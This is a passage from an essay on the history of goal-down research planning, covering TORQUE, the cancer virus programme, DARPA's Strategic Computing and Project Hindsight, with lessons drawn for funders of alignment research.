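where progress is a share of the most that anyone could achieve in the year with unlimited funds, and D is the spending that would achieve 63% of it. Each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. Planners multiplied each technology's progress by its worth and looked for the division of the budget with the highest total.

Suppose technologies A and B have worths of 0.6 and 0.4, but D is $10 million for A and only $2 million for B. With $3 million to spend, dividing the money in proportion to worth gives $1.8 million to A and $1.2 million to B, for a total of 0.279. The best division gives about $0.5 million to A and $2.5 million to B, for a total of 0.315. B gets most of the money despite its lower worth because it advances much faster per dollar.

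This formula is much closer to marginal value than a relevance number, and it shows that planners in 1968 understood the difference. However, it compares each technology only with its own best possible year. If unlimited money could double the performance of A but improve B by just 1%, full progress would still count as 1 for both. The scaled weights of siblings in a tree have the same weakness.

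### TORQUE, step by step

In 1967 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering set up a committee from all the services. Its task was to show how current exploratory development served future military objectives, and to find a balanced way to fund it. The committee produced TORQUE, short for Technology or Research Quantitative Utility Evaluation, which divides the next year's budget among technical objectives. As Trozzo describes it, the procedure has six steps:

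1. Senior officials list the military's main missions and give each a weight.
2. A team of users, technologists and systems analysts proposes weapons for each mission and makes a rough design of each weapon.
3. The team derives technical objectives from the designs and scores how critical each objective is to each weapon in each mission. The score is 1.0 if the weapon can't provide the capability without it, 0.7 for a major contribution, 0.5 for a major cost saving and 0.3 for a refinement, with other scores down to zero.
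4. The team sets the earliest and latest dates at which each weapon would need the objective.
5. A second team, of scientists and engineers, merges objectives that are sufficiently alike and estimates what each would cost, year by year, to finish by the latest date.
6. A computer searches for the division of next year's budget with the greatest total "military utility".

The utility of one technical objective is

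u = R × Σ W·C·t

where W is the weight of a mission, C is how critical the objective is to a weapon in that mission, and t is a score for finishing at the right time. The planner adds up these products for every weapon and mission, then multiplies by R, the share of the objective's total cost that next year's spending would cover. The timing score is 1 between the earliest and latest dates. It falls to zero if the work finishes two years too early or two years too late.

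Trozzo illustrates the scores with two missions, weighted 100 and 90. The first technical objective scores 0.3 for weapon B in the first mission, 0.7 for the same weapon in the second, and 1.0 for weapon D in the second. If it arrives on time for both weapons, the sum is 100 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.7 + 90 × 1.0 = 183. (This leaves out a further weapon for which he gives no score.)

The rest of the example is invented. Suppose the objective will cost $10 million, weapon B needs it in 1977 or 1978, and weapon D needs it in 1976 or 1977. With more money next year, the work would finish earlier.

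| Spending next year | Finish | Timing score for B | Timing score for D | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1978 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| $2 million | 1977 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 36.6 |
| $3 million | 1976 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 41.0 |
| $4 million | 1975 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 18.0 |

With $2 million, for instance, the objective is on time for both weapons and a fifth of its cost is covered, so its utility is 0.2 × 183 = 36.6.

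The fourth million lowers the utility by more than half, because the technology would be ready too soon. TORQUE's designers reasoned that money spent on an early finish might have done more good elsewhere. But the computer already compares every objective with the other uses of the money, so the timing score counts that cost a second time. A technology that is ready in 1975 is normally still available in 1977. In alignment, the same rule would give no credit for solving a problem two years before anyone needed the solution.

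The first million adds 13.8 to the utility, and the second adds 22.8. TORQUE's procedure allocates money in order of utility gained per dollar, so when returns increase like this, the allocation can depend on how far ahead the planner calculates. Suppose the budget is $2 million and a rival objective gains 15 from each of its first two millions. A planner who considers only the next million at each step gives both to the rival and gets 30, although spending both on the first objective would give 36.6.

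### What TORQUE's sum leaves out

TORQUE improved on a plain relevance tree by taking account of cost. For the same spending, R is larger for an inexpensive objective than for an expensive one. But the formula leaves out the chance that the work fails. As Trozzo observes, TORQUE treats development as more or less precisely predictable in its technical results, timing and cost.

Its designers also added up the contributions of objectives that depend on one another, even though a weapon is an AND node that needs all its essential parts. In Trozzo's example, a second technical objective scores 1.0 for weapon B in the first mission, which by definition means that B can't provide the desired capability there without it. The first objective scores only 0.3 for the same use. If planners abandon the second objective, improving B with the first does nothing for that mission, yet the first objective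 still gets 100 × 0.3 = 30 points.

Alternatives cause the opposite problem. Weapons that could perform the same mission are often substitutes, so they sit under an OR node, but TORQUE gives each of them the mission's full weight. If everything is on time, the second objective's total is 100 × 1.0 for weapon B, 100 × 0.5 for weapon C and 90 × 0.3 for weapon D, or 177, compared with 183 for the first objective. If the team lists weapon C as two slightly different designs, the second objective's total rises by 50 to 227 and passes the first, even though weapon C has no new use.

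Splitting an item in a relevance tree reduces the weight of each part, but splitting a weapon in TORQUE increases the credit of every technology it uses. TORQUE's manuals did not specify how the team should choose the number of weapons, so this effect could depend on who took part.

### The 1972 review

Trozzo's review covered ten methods that defence organizations had used or proposed. PATTERN wasn't among them, so its verdict doesn't apply to PATTERN directly, though several of the ten used the same kind of expert weights. The review drew partly on visits to government and industrial laboratories and on interviews with professionals and managers who did this sort of development work.

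Seven of the methods were more quantitative. Four of them, TORQUE, the methods from the Naval Ordnance and Flight Dynamics laboratories, and an unfinished proposal called Industrial Analog, reduced each project to a single measure of merit and then calculated exactly how much money it should get. Industrial Analog would have divided defence research money in the same pattern as American industry's own research spending, on the theory that what produced commercial success might also produce national security. The other three methods, two from the Army and one from the Air Force, left some important factors to managers' judgement.

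Trozzo's most serious criticism was that most of the quantitative methods treated projects, weapons and military requirements as independent. TORQUE's recommended way of weighting missions requires this independence because it assumes that the value of several missions together is the sum of their separate values. Nobody had shown that the assumption held, and Trozzo thought it probably failed in many significant cases. Where it failed, the planners' carefully calculated values could be highly inaccurate.

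Risk was the other large omission. A project can cost too much, finish late and fall short technically, often all at once, but the methods had no adequate way to consider these outcomes together. Planners instead entered single estimates as if they were certain. They also lacked guidance on whether to count costs such as the use of government land or money from other budgets.

Trozzo also objected that many of the formulas worked backwards. Planners were supposed to derive research from military needs, but when a computer divided money among technologies, the allocation also determined which weapons would become possible and which missions would get more attention. Few people other than the methods' designers could follow the calculations well enough to notice. A manager who can't follow them can't easily tell whether a project lost its funding because of a sound judgement or a duplicated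 line in a list of weapons.

He concluded that the Defense Department should not use any of the more quantitative methods in their existing form. He still recommended further work on quantification, because a rigorous structure could help organize information, keep weapons specialists in touch with technologists and research managers, and support a systematic search for useful projects. These benefits come mostly from building and discussing the structure, and don't require anyone to base decisions on its totals.

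In the meantime, Trozzo suggested that managers consider one of the looser frameworks. These recorded the information a decision required and made it visible at every level of management. They also started from a specific set of future weapons, so the chosen projects were likely to fit together. Because they didn't produce a single "optimum" budget, they were less likely to mislead.

But he criticized the looser methods too. Because planners focused tightly on a few weapons, they considered fewer projects. Managers also had to weigh risk and importance without guidance, and they kept much of their reasoning in their heads, so others could not check it or use it as a common standard. UK AISI's division of a safety case into open problems is closer to these methods than to TORQUE, and it may have the same strengths and weaknesses. Problems that come from one argument should fit together well,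 but they may leave out research that would support a different argument.

The ten methods, which the services developed over a decade, included no way to learn whether they improved research. None used past allocations and their results, and none had a procedure for checking whether laboratories followed the recommended budget or whether the resulting programme was better than one managers had put together informally.

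Trozzo proposed three kinds of test. The first would measure how widely technologists and managers differed in their estimates. The second would compare the budgets that resulted when different groups applied the same method, when one group applied it at different times, and when one group applied different methods. The third would check whether the programme a method produced was better than the alternatives. He also wanted laboratories to keep continuous records of spending, timing and results in the same categories as the allocation method. An alignment funder could run the first two tests within a few months. The third takes years, and it becomes impossible if the funder redraws the tree each year without recording what happened to the old branches.

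### Critics and supporters

Forecasters in this period distinguished exploratory forecasting, which predicts how technology is likely to develop, from normative forecasting, which starts from a desired future and works back to what people should do now. Relevance trees are a normative method. Roberts, at MIT's Sloan School of Management, critically appraised both kinds of forecasting in *Exploratory and normative technological forecasting* (1969).

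The Naval Ordnance Laboratory's method shows why it is hard to judge either kind alone. Its relevance numbers were calculated directly from forecasts, so they couldn't be more reliable than those forecasts. Suppose forecasters expect three technologies to be inadequate, adequate and more than adequate for a goal, which gives them shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If a slightly more hopeful forecast moves the first from inadequate to adequate, the shares become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first technology loses almost a third of its weight even though the Navy's needs haven't changed.

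Hetman listed Roberts's paper among his references in 1977, but still recommended relevance trees both for finding new areas of development and for choosing between projects. This advice came from an outline by the European Industrial Research Management Association, which drew on the experience of leading firms. To partly address the neglect of risk, the outline suggested using past trends to estimate how likely a project was to reach its targets. Past trends are less useful for a problem that nobody has solved before than for an engine that improves a little every year.

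Hetman supported a fairly modest use of trees. He thought they could help estimate the relative importance of items at different levels, and that the choice of method depended on the purpose, the available data and the people doing the work. Trozzo could have agreed with much of this. The claim that a computer could use such estimates to calculate the best budget was harder to defend.

### Beyond the United States

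The idea also appealed to officials in centrally planned economies, where the state already set goals and allocated much of the money. Szakasits, who worked for Hungary's national committee for technical development, proposed using relevance trees for a national research plan. He listed four groups of aims: better consumption, better infrastructure, more advanced production, and a higher level of technical and general education. Planners would derive research tasks from these aims and score each on its importance and economic effect.

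Szakasits's scoring table was much simpler than TORQUE's. Each task got 0 to 3 points for importance and 0 to 3 for economic effect, and planners added the two. An "absolutely necessary" task with no economic effect therefore got 3 points, the same as an "unnecessary" one with an above-average effect. He also wanted planners' estimates of a project's value to account for its chance of success and how long the results would take, which TORQUE's designers had not done. He accepted that so many factors were hard to measure that only experts could settle the final order.

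The lecture was a proposal and doesn't show that Hungary adopted the scheme. Soviet forecasters also wrote about PATTERN, but it is unclear how much PATTERN influenced Soviet research budgets.

### How firms chose research in the 1980s

In the mid-1980s a task force of the US House of Representatives wanted to know whether Congress could treat research spending as an investment and measure the returns. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, responded with *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986). Its staff searched the literature, consulted economists and policy analysts, and interviewed people who made research decisions in industry and government.

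They found that even in business, research decisions were "much more the result of open communication followed by judgment" than of quantification. A firm can often put a price on success, and it keeps at least part of the benefit. Government agencies and alignment funders lack these advantages, so formulas are unlikely to be more useful to them than to firms.

The finding covers how firms chose projects, though, not how well they chose. Managers may have avoided formulas because the formulas were poor guides, or because a formula would have limited their freedom to decide. The finding is also consistent with using trees to organize a discussion, since people can talk through a tree and then use their judgement.

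The Office of Technology Assessment gave further reasons to doubt that past returns could guide a research budget. Economists had estimated that private research and development returned more than 20% a year to the firms that paid for it and more than 40% to society, but they had found comparable returns on federal research only in a few applied programmes, in agriculture, aeronautics and energy. Even the successful estimates were averages over all past spending, so they were of little use in predicting the return on additional spending.

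Investment models also require estimates of the value of each possible benefit and the chance of getting it. For basic research, these estimates are usually unavailable in advance because the main benefit is new and often unexpected knowledge. The agency thought some habits of good investors were still useful, such as spreading the risk over several projects when the outcome is very uncertain. A planner who follows that advice doesn't need exact weights and wouldn't fund only the top item on a ranked list.

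A formula also needs someone with the authority to apply it. TORQUE's designers assumed that senior officials could agree on one set of weights for the military's missions. The agency found no equivalent for federal research as a whole. Six agencies each had more than 5% of the research budget. In each house of Congress, three authorizing committees and six largely independent appropriations subcommittees examined parts of it. The one White House office that considered the whole research budget had no power to set it. Alignment research has a similar problem because companies, governments and charities fund it separately, and none can set weights for the others.

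## Two national programmes planned from the goal down: cancer and machine intelligence

The defence planners of the 1960s left little evidence of how their trees affected research, but two other American programmes left much more. The National Cancer Institute spent tens of millions of dollars a year looking for human cancer viruses, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about a billion dollars over ten years on machine intelligence. Planners in both programmes worked back from a goal to the research it seemed to need, so their expectations can be compared with what happened.

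Neither programme set its budget with relevance numbers like those Honeywell used in PATTERN. The virus planners put research in order without weighting it. The institute later asked scientists to score the branches of a much larger National Cancer Plan, but its staff then projected a budget very different from what the scores implied. DARPA's planners drew a pyramid of technologies without weights. The two programmes are therefore better evidence about planning from a goal than about calculating priorities from a weighted tree.

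### The search for a leukaemia virus

In the 1950s, researchers showed that viruses cause leukaemia in mice. If a virus also caused it in people, a vaccine might prevent it. In 1964 Congress gave the National Cancer Institute an extra $10 million to pursue this idea, and the institute's director asked Carl Baker, Louis Carrese and the virologist Frank Rauscher to plan the work. They shut themselves away for three weeks that September. Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* describes what followed in detail, though he wrote it partly to defend the programme's reputation.

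The planners called their method the convergence technique. Engineers of the time scheduled projects such as the Polaris missile with network charts, which show every task, how long it should take and which other tasks have to finish first. Carrese and Baker (1967) explained in *The Convergence Technique* that such charts suit research badly, because nobody can say how long it will take to find, for example, an unknown virus. They therefore kept the order of the steps and dropped the precise dates. They arranged projects by "research logic", meaning what scientists need to know before the next step makes sense, and matched the projects with the staff, materials, buildings and money they required.

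The chart also marked decision points, and for each one the planners wrote down the decision, the criteria for making it and the information researchers would have to collect first. A relevance tree has no equivalent, since a weight of 0.3 doesn't show which result would justify moving to the next stage.

The programme began as the Special Virus Leukemia Program and later became the Special Virus Cancer Program. The table compares its four planned phases with what happened.

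| Phase | Planned result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify unknown viruses and grow them | Researchers found many in animals, but by 1972 none that clearly caused human leukaemia |
| 2 | Produce large amounts of pure virus and antibodies | Contractors did this for animal viruses |
| 3 | Prove that a virus causes human leukaemia, and develop a vaccine | Not achieved |
| 4 | Test the vaccine or other measures in the field | Never reached |

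These phases form an AND node because a vaccine requires success in all of them. To save time, the planners had some teams prepare for mass production while others were still looking for a virus.

The whole plan depended on an assumption, which the planners stated openly, that at least one virus is essential in causing at least one kind of human leukaemia and stays in the patient's body. There was some evidence for this. Using an electron microscope, researchers had seen particles resembling the mouse virus in 8 of just over 50 blood samples from children with leukaemia, and in none from 86 healthy people.

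There were also warning signs. Monkeys injected with cells from a human lymphoma seemed to have caught the cancer, but a researcher then found identical-looking bone-marrow damage in uninjected monkeys. In July 1964, Robert Miller reported that epidemiologists had no convincing evidence of leukaemia spreading among people as a virus would. Two months later the planners put Miller in charge of the programme's epidemiology. Baker concedes that he and his colleagues paid too little attention to Miller's point.

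In 1963 Ray Bryan, who led an earlier task force on cancer viruses, told colleagues that a few years without finding a human cancer virus would not prove that none existed, but would be a reason to reconsider the approach. The 1964 chart had decision points for moving the work forward, but it was 1971 before the planners added "monitoring points", at which they would ask whether the programme's structure was still right.

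The assumption turned out to be true, but not in a way that saved the plan. In 1980 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the institute reported a virus, now called HTLV-1, that causes a rare leukaemia in adults. No virus has proved to be the essential cause of the common childhood leukaemia that the planners most wanted to prevent. Christiano's alignment tree has a similar weakness, because everything in its lower half depends on his forecast that the important AI systems will be learning systems. That forecast has held up much better than the virus planners' assumption, but in both cases a single belief near the top determined the value of most of the leaves.

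### Who planned the work and who was paid for it

The virus programme bought most of its research through contracts, which let the institute specify the work, whereas grants let scientists propose a project and largely decide how to carry it out. Baker argued that the programme needed this control because its subproblems were interdependent, and one team's experiments often required cells, viruses or antibodies from another.

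The spending grew quickly. By June 1965 the institute had signed 48 contracts and committed $9.93 million of the original $10 million. In the 1973 fiscal year it spent $42 million on 131 contracts, according to a news report reproduced by the Cancer History Project (1974). That is about $320,000 per contract. The institute's 188 grants for cancer virus research the year before averaged about $59,000.

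Many scientists objected to the arrangement, and the institute's advisory board appointed a nine-member committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder to investigate. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, the committee, which reported in 1974, thought the programme deserved continued support but needed drastic changes in its administration and funding. It wanted to move most of the research to grants, spread the work among more scientists and change the groups that reviewed it. In its reply, the institute stressed that the committee supported the research itself, and said the basic issue was whether contracts were the best way to fund it.

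Baker's own lists help to explain the complaint about reviewers. He names 15 of the programme's 105 consultants in 1971, and at least six of those 15 also directed contracts for it. The working groups that planned new research also reviewed proposals to carry it out. The earlier task force worked in much the same way. In January 1963, one member submitted a contract proposal for his own university four days after the task force discussed the work.

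This doesn't show that the contracts were poor. In a young field, the people who know most about a branch of research often want money to work on it, and an alignment funder who asks experts to draw a tree will have the same problem. The conflict of interest is more serious than in ordinary grant review, because the experts judge one another's proposals and also decide which kinds of proposal the goal requires. The funder could ask one group to draw the tree and another to review proposals, although a small field may not have enough experts for both.

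### The National Cancer Plan

In January 1971 President Nixon proposed an extra $100 million for a campaign to cure cancer. At a Senate hearing that March, Edward Kennedy pressed Baker, by then the institute's director, on whether the institute had an overall plan for cancer research. Baker said no because his superiors had not yet approved the draft. He later called this answer a mistake. The institute wanted a large plan partly to guide research and partly to justify its budget to politicians.

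Baker drew most of the tree himself. The goal was to reduce the number of people who get cancer, fall ill from it or die of it. Below this were seven objectives, 36 "approaches", 162 "approach elements" and 668 "project areas", each about the size of a grant. Carrese suggested wrapping the triangular chart into a circle, with the goal at the centre. From October 1971, about 250 scientists met in panels at Airlie House, a conference centre in Virginia, to revise the tree. Baker quotes the historian Richard Rettig, who ranked this as the largest planning effort in the history of biomedical research.

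The scientists mostly accepted the goal and the objectives, which were too general to cause disagreement. They were also comfortable with the project areas, which resembled the grants they already knew. They had difficulty with the two levels in between. Baker thought this was because few of them had ever dealt with a block of research larger than a grant.

Another explanation is that the middle levels contain the plan's most doubtful claims. Saying which set of experiments would be enough to reach an objective is much harder than agreeing that doctors should cure more patients, or than a specialist judging whether one experiment is worth doing. Baker also says the institute's staff developed these middle categories while preparing budget requests. Categories that help explain spending to Congress may not follow the real connections between research problems, just as Alexander thought everyday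 headings failed to match the real parts of a kettle.

The institute then asked participants to rank the objectives and approaches and divide an imaginary budget of about $1 billion among them, and 87 did so. Some of the scientists at Airlie House doubted that anyone could make such judgements. The institute's staff afterwards made their own projection for 1974, using the scientists' answers and information on resources and on the links between parts of the plan.

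| Objective | Average priority (1 is highest) | Scientists' share of the budget | Staff's share for 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make outside causes of cancer less harmful | 3.2 | 16% | 15% |
| Make people less susceptible | 3.5 | 14% | 12% |
| Stop cells from becoming cancerous | 3.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Stop cancerous cells from forming tumours | 3.4 | 13% | 6% |
| Detect and diagnose cancer | 3.4 | 14% | 6% |
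| Treat patients | 3.3 | 23% | 49% |
| Rehabilitate patients | 5.7 | 4% | 0.3% |

An equal split among seven objectives would give each one 14.3%. On average, the scientists gave five of them between 13% and 16% each, as the experiments on drift towards equal shares would predict. But strong disagreements could also have cancelled out in the averages, or the scientists may have sincerely believed that the five objectives deserved similar amounts.

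The shape of the tree may have mattered more than any single score. Prevention had four of the seven objectives and received 59% of the scientists' budget, while treatment had one and received 23%. If Baker had divided treatment into surgery, radiation and drugs, and combined some of the prevention objectives, the splitting effect suggests that treatment would have received a larger share. The scientists' numbers clearly did not determine the staff's budget, which gave prevention 45% and treatment 49%. The staff's total was only $419 million, so they may have had good reasons to concentrate the money.

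One of the scores also looks like an artefact of the tree. Expanding the country's capacity to rehabilitate patients had the best average rank of any approach, 1.5, even though rehabilitation came last among the objectives. This is probably because participants ranked each approach only against others under the same objective. Rehabilitation had just two approaches, so each would average 1.5 if participants had no preference between them.

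The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body of doctors and scientists, had a more basic objection. Its reviewers thought the plan implied that a national headquarters could direct the whole effort and that scientists already had nearly all the important ideas, and they wanted it to allow more for surprises.

Baker could answer that he had never intended to direct everything. He had told Kennedy that exploratory research needed individual scientists, not central control, and the institute continued to award grants for it. But a chart with hundreds of grant-sized projects suggests that planners know what the grants should be for. Ernest Borek, a microbiologist who took part in the planning, recalled that the final list of research still to be done ran to more than a foot of paper in fine print. Such a comprehensive list gives a funder little help in choosing what to support.

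By the end of 1974 the planning had mostly stopped. Baker writes that the plan was "never directly used as a management tool", although that had been one of the main reasons for making it. The National Cancer Plan is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an organization follows a tree of subproblems, but better evidence that hundreds of experts can spend months on one without changing how the organization makes decisions.

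### Where two cancer discoveries came from

Critics of planned research sometimes argue that the important advances in cancer came from outside it. Two discoveries about tumour viruses are a good test of this claim, because both transformed cancer research while the virus programme was running.

In 1970, Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani at the University of Wisconsin and David Baltimore at MIT independently discovered the enzyme reverse transcriptase. Cells normally copy genetic information from DNA into RNA. Some tumour viruses carry their genes as RNA, and reverse transcriptase copies these genes into DNA, which can then become part of the infected cell's own genes. Biologists could also use the enzyme to make DNA copies of RNA in the laboratory.

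Temin and Mizutani acknowledged a grant from the National Cancer Institute, and Baltimore acknowledged grants from the US Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society. So the virus programme didn't commission the discovery, but it did help. Baltimore thanked Rauscher, one of the programme's three original planners, and other researchers at the institute for helping to provide the viruses he used.

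In 1971 the programme began six contracts on reverse transcriptase, including one with Baltimore. It also paid Joseph and Dorothy Beard to grow large quantities of a chicken leukaemia virus, from which other laboratories could extract the enzyme. Such materials were not yet on sale. The 1964 planners could not have listed an enzyme that nobody knew about, but in this case central planning did not stop the institute from adding it to the programme within about a year.

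The second discovery concerned a virus that causes tumours in chickens. Hidesaburo Hanafusa, who had a contract with the programme, studied a mutant of this virus that turned chicken cells cancerous at 36°C. When he warmed the cells to 41°C, they returned to normal within four hours, although the virus could multiply at either temperature. Several laboratories later traced the cancerous change to a single viral gene, src.

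In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt made a strand of DNA that matched src and used it to look for the gene in healthy birds. They found a closely related gene in normal cells. The virus had evidently picked up src from a cell. This showed that a cancer gene can begin as one of the body's own genes, and it shifted attention from infection to how ordinary genes go wrong.

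The virus programme has a stronger claim to part of the credit here. Bishop had received one of its 1971 contracts on reverse transcriptase, and Vogt was one of its consultants. The 1976 paper acknowledges a contract from the programme as well as ordinary grants. Robert Huebner and George Todaro, who worked closely with the programme, had proposed in 1969 that normal cells contain inherited cancer genes that can be switched on. They were right that normal cells contain such genes, but Huebner thought some of them had originally come from viruses, whereas the virus that carries src had taken it from a cell.

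The claim that these advances came from elsewhere is closer to the truth if "elsewhere" means outside the planned route, but it is wrong if it means outside the institute or without the programme's help. Neither discovery was a step towards the vaccine in the 1964 plan, which put work of mainly basic interest in a supplementary, non-critical category. Medical research often proves useful outside the area it was meant for, and these discoveries were at least useful in the same field.

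The programme's most lasting contribution was probably its supply of shared materials, including standardized cells, purified viruses, antibodies and enzymes. A single laboratory has little reason to produce these for everyone else, and they remained useful after the search for a leukaemia vaccine failed. Scientists later used the same tools and knowledge to study AIDS, which is also caused by a virus with reverse transcriptase. Baker quotes James Watson, who complained in 1982 of an "unfair public misconception" that the programme had failed, though Watson had been one of its consultants and was not a neutral judge. Robin Scheffler, an MIT historian with less of a stake in the programme's reputation, told The Cancer Letter that it was like a Moonshot to a planet that people couldn't agree existed, but his history of it traces how the gamble paid off.

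### DARPA's pyramid

The Strategic Computing programme ran from 1983 to 1993. Its planners put three military applications at the top of their plan. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists these as an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. The next level down held the abilities these applications would need, such as vision, speech recognition, language understanding and reasoning with expert knowledge. New kinds of computer and better microchips formed the base.

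The needs of each layer set the goals for the one below it. A self-driving vehicle needed vision software to see the road, the software needed a much faster computer than the vehicle could then carry, and that computer needed better chips. According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, planners expected each field to advance separately while also contributing to the others, and the separately developed parts to be connected afterwards. In Simon's terms, they treated machine intelligence as nearly decomposable.

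The people behind the programme disagreed about how seriously to take the top of the pyramid. According to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the computer scientist Robert Kahn conceived the programme as a source of patronage for his professional community. Kahn thought technology was too uncertain for anyone to name its applications in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was more willing to name them, which is a large part of why he was the one who sold the programme to Washington, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper seems to have shared some of Kahn's doubts, but he knew that he had to pitch specific applications to get a larger budget.

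The three applications were therefore both goals and arguments for funding. The programme mostly failed if they were the real goals, but it did rather well if they were mainly a way to pay for better computers and software. Anyone judging an alignment tree by its results has to ask whether the items at the top are real goals or mainly a way to fund the work below them.

The links between the layers were the weakest part of the plan. Each layer was supposed to build on the one below, but work on all of them began within a few years. The teams building the applications could not wait for new computers or vision software, so they started with existing ones. The Army's vehicle could follow roads and avoid some obstacles at a test site in Colorado, but shadows and changes in the light caused it to make errors. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s without a vehicle that soldiers could use.

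General software also fell short of what particular applications needed. Much of the plan relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA paid companies to develop general tools for building them. But a pilot's assistant and a naval planning system need different rules and have to work at different speeds, so the team building each application still had to do much of the hard work.

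Individual layers did better. The programme helped establish computers with many processors working in parallel, which scientists used for large calculations that had little to do with robots or pilots. Speech recognition improved considerably. Battle management came closest to the original plan. The Navy's Pacific Fleet tried out expert systems for planning at its headquarters in Hawaii. Battle management was an easier task than driving the vehicle because naval staff could supply information and check the answers, while the vehicle had to interpret the road itself.

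Most later researchers worked on vision, language or planning separately, and DARPA did not return to integrated systems on this scale until the 2000s. Shared work is easier to plan when its users need roughly the same thing. The virus programme could supply the same purified enzyme to dozens of laboratories, but a vision program that works on one vehicle may fail on another with a different camera or computer.

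### The place of neural networks

The 1983 plan relied mainly on rules and symbols written by people. It had no separate branch for neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of today's leading AI systems. Few experts then expected much from them. Interest revived in the mid-1980s, after researchers demonstrated a practical way to train networks with several layers. DARPA commissioned a study of the field in 1987 and then funded some research in it.

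One success came from a project that Strategic Computing supported, a self-driving van built at Carnegie Mellon University. The planners had left neural networks out of the programme and funded the van to test other methods. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a student at the university, trained a small neural network to steer the van by showing the network images of roads and the correct direction for each. It was one of the van's best driving systems.

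The omission of neural networks shows how incomplete an expert tree can be, but it was not necessarily a mistake on the evidence available in 1983. The networks of that decade were tiny, and researchers lacked the data and computing power behind modern systems. A large neural network programme might have disappointed its funders just as badly.

The lowest layer of the pyramid had an advantage because faster computers were useful whichever approach to intelligence succeeded. Software for writing expert rules was useful mainly if expert systems succeeded. An alignment funder who is unsure what kind of AI will matter in ten years could similarly favour tools that would be useful for several kinds. The drawback is that general tools may not fit any particular problem very well, which was the case with DARPA's expert-system software.

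### What the same money might have done

To judge whether either plan was worthwhile, we would need to know what the money would have achieved without it. At the time, the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria were among those who said on national television that the cancer programme was being funded at the expense of basic research, as The Cancer Letter reported. Benno Schmidt, who chaired the president's panel on cancer, replied that nobody could be sure the programme had caused the cuts at other institutes, but that it was also hard to prove that it hadn't. A report from his panel, preserved by the National Cancer Institute, describes equally vehement complaints that the programme spent too much on basic research and that it spent too little.

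The closest thing to a comparison group is the institute's own grants for research on cancer viruses. The contracts cost $31.9 million in 1971, and the grants cost $11.0 million in the following fiscal year. Counting important discoveries per dollar would make the grants look better partly because the contracts had paid for viruses and enzymes that scientists with grants used. Some laboratories, including Bishop's, had both kinds of support. The contracts also bought animals, cell cultures and safety equipment, which rarely lead to a famous paper.

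DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004 with a prize for crossing a desert course, and left the competing teams to choose their own methods. No vehicle finished that year, but five did in 2005. Their success may owe more to two more decades of progress in computers, sensors and software than to DARPA's choice to set a goal without breaking it into subproblems. Strategic Computing had helped to pay for some of that progress. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. If so, a prize in 1984 would probably have failed as well.

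The work on src shows that centrally planned programmes can contribute to basic discoveries, and the Army's vehicle shows that a detailed plan doesn't guarantee that separately developed parts will fit together. But two cases can't show how often plans succeed or whether trees do better than grants on average. These two are also unusual, because both programmes were large and controversial enough for people to write their histories. A small plan that worked, or wasted a few million dollars, without attracting attention would be much harder to find.

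## Studies that trace advances back to their sources

Tracing studies cover more cases than a history of one or two programmes. Researchers choose some finished advances and trace the discoveries and inventions each one needed back to earlier work. They then sort that work by what the people doing it were trying to achieve, and count how much falls into each class. The share that was not aimed at the eventual use suggests how much a funder planning down from the goal would have missed.

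Three American studies from the 1960s and 1970s became the standard evidence on where advances come from. The share of research they counted as not aimed at the eventual use ranges from almost nothing to about 70%.

### Project Hindsight

In July 1965 the Pentagon's director of research ordered Project Hindsight, a search for the research behind 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment. One question was whether the Defense Department needed a large research budget of its own or could rely on science that NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of scientists and engineers, mostly from the department, examined systems such as the Polaris missile, a torpedo, a cargo plane and a night-vision scope. They looked for whatever was new compared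 with the equipment each system replaced, and traced it back to "events", each running from a new idea to the first demonstration that it could work.

The teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found. Sherwin and Isenson (1967), who led the project, reported that a recognized defence need had motivated nearly 95% of these events. Only 0.3%, or about two, came from undirected science, meaning research done simply to extend knowledge.

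The department also compared these results with spending. Industry and other agencies had provided about 40% of the money for science and technology in the relevant areas, but only about 5% of the knowledge used in the weapons. This comparison is more informative than a count of events because it accounts for how much research each group funded. But research meant for weapons should be more useful in weapons than other research, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of that other research. Many scientists attacked the study. According to Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, officials at other agencies doubted that it was directly relevant to the usefulness of basic research in general, though they considered using its methods themselves.

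Some of Hindsight's findings count against detailed planning, although the study is often treated as a victory for planned research. About 41% of the events for the Lance missile, and about 60% of those for Minuteman II, happened after engineers had started developing the weapon. In at least three cases, including Lance, development began only after someone gave an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events showed that it didn't. The designers had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience, so a tree drawn when development began would have left out many subproblems or marked them as solved.

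More than 80% of the events were also used in more than one weapon, so most of this research would have belonged on several branches at once. The project's leaders had hoped to calculate how much each dollar of research added to a weapon's value, but they never managed to, because a better weapon came from combining many small advances and nobody could find a sound way to divide the credit among them.

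Some important scientific contributions came from people their field did not regard as leading experts. In the cases Hindsight examined, other specialists knew about the work but disagreed about its merit, and the person who eventually succeeded had to move away and find new funding. The project's final report concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding. Hindsight's findings support aiming research at a known need, but they give little support to the idea that experts can list and rank that research in advance.

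### Longer histories

NSF, whose main business is basic research, paid for a study of its own. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago carried it out and published it as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES. It covered five innovations:

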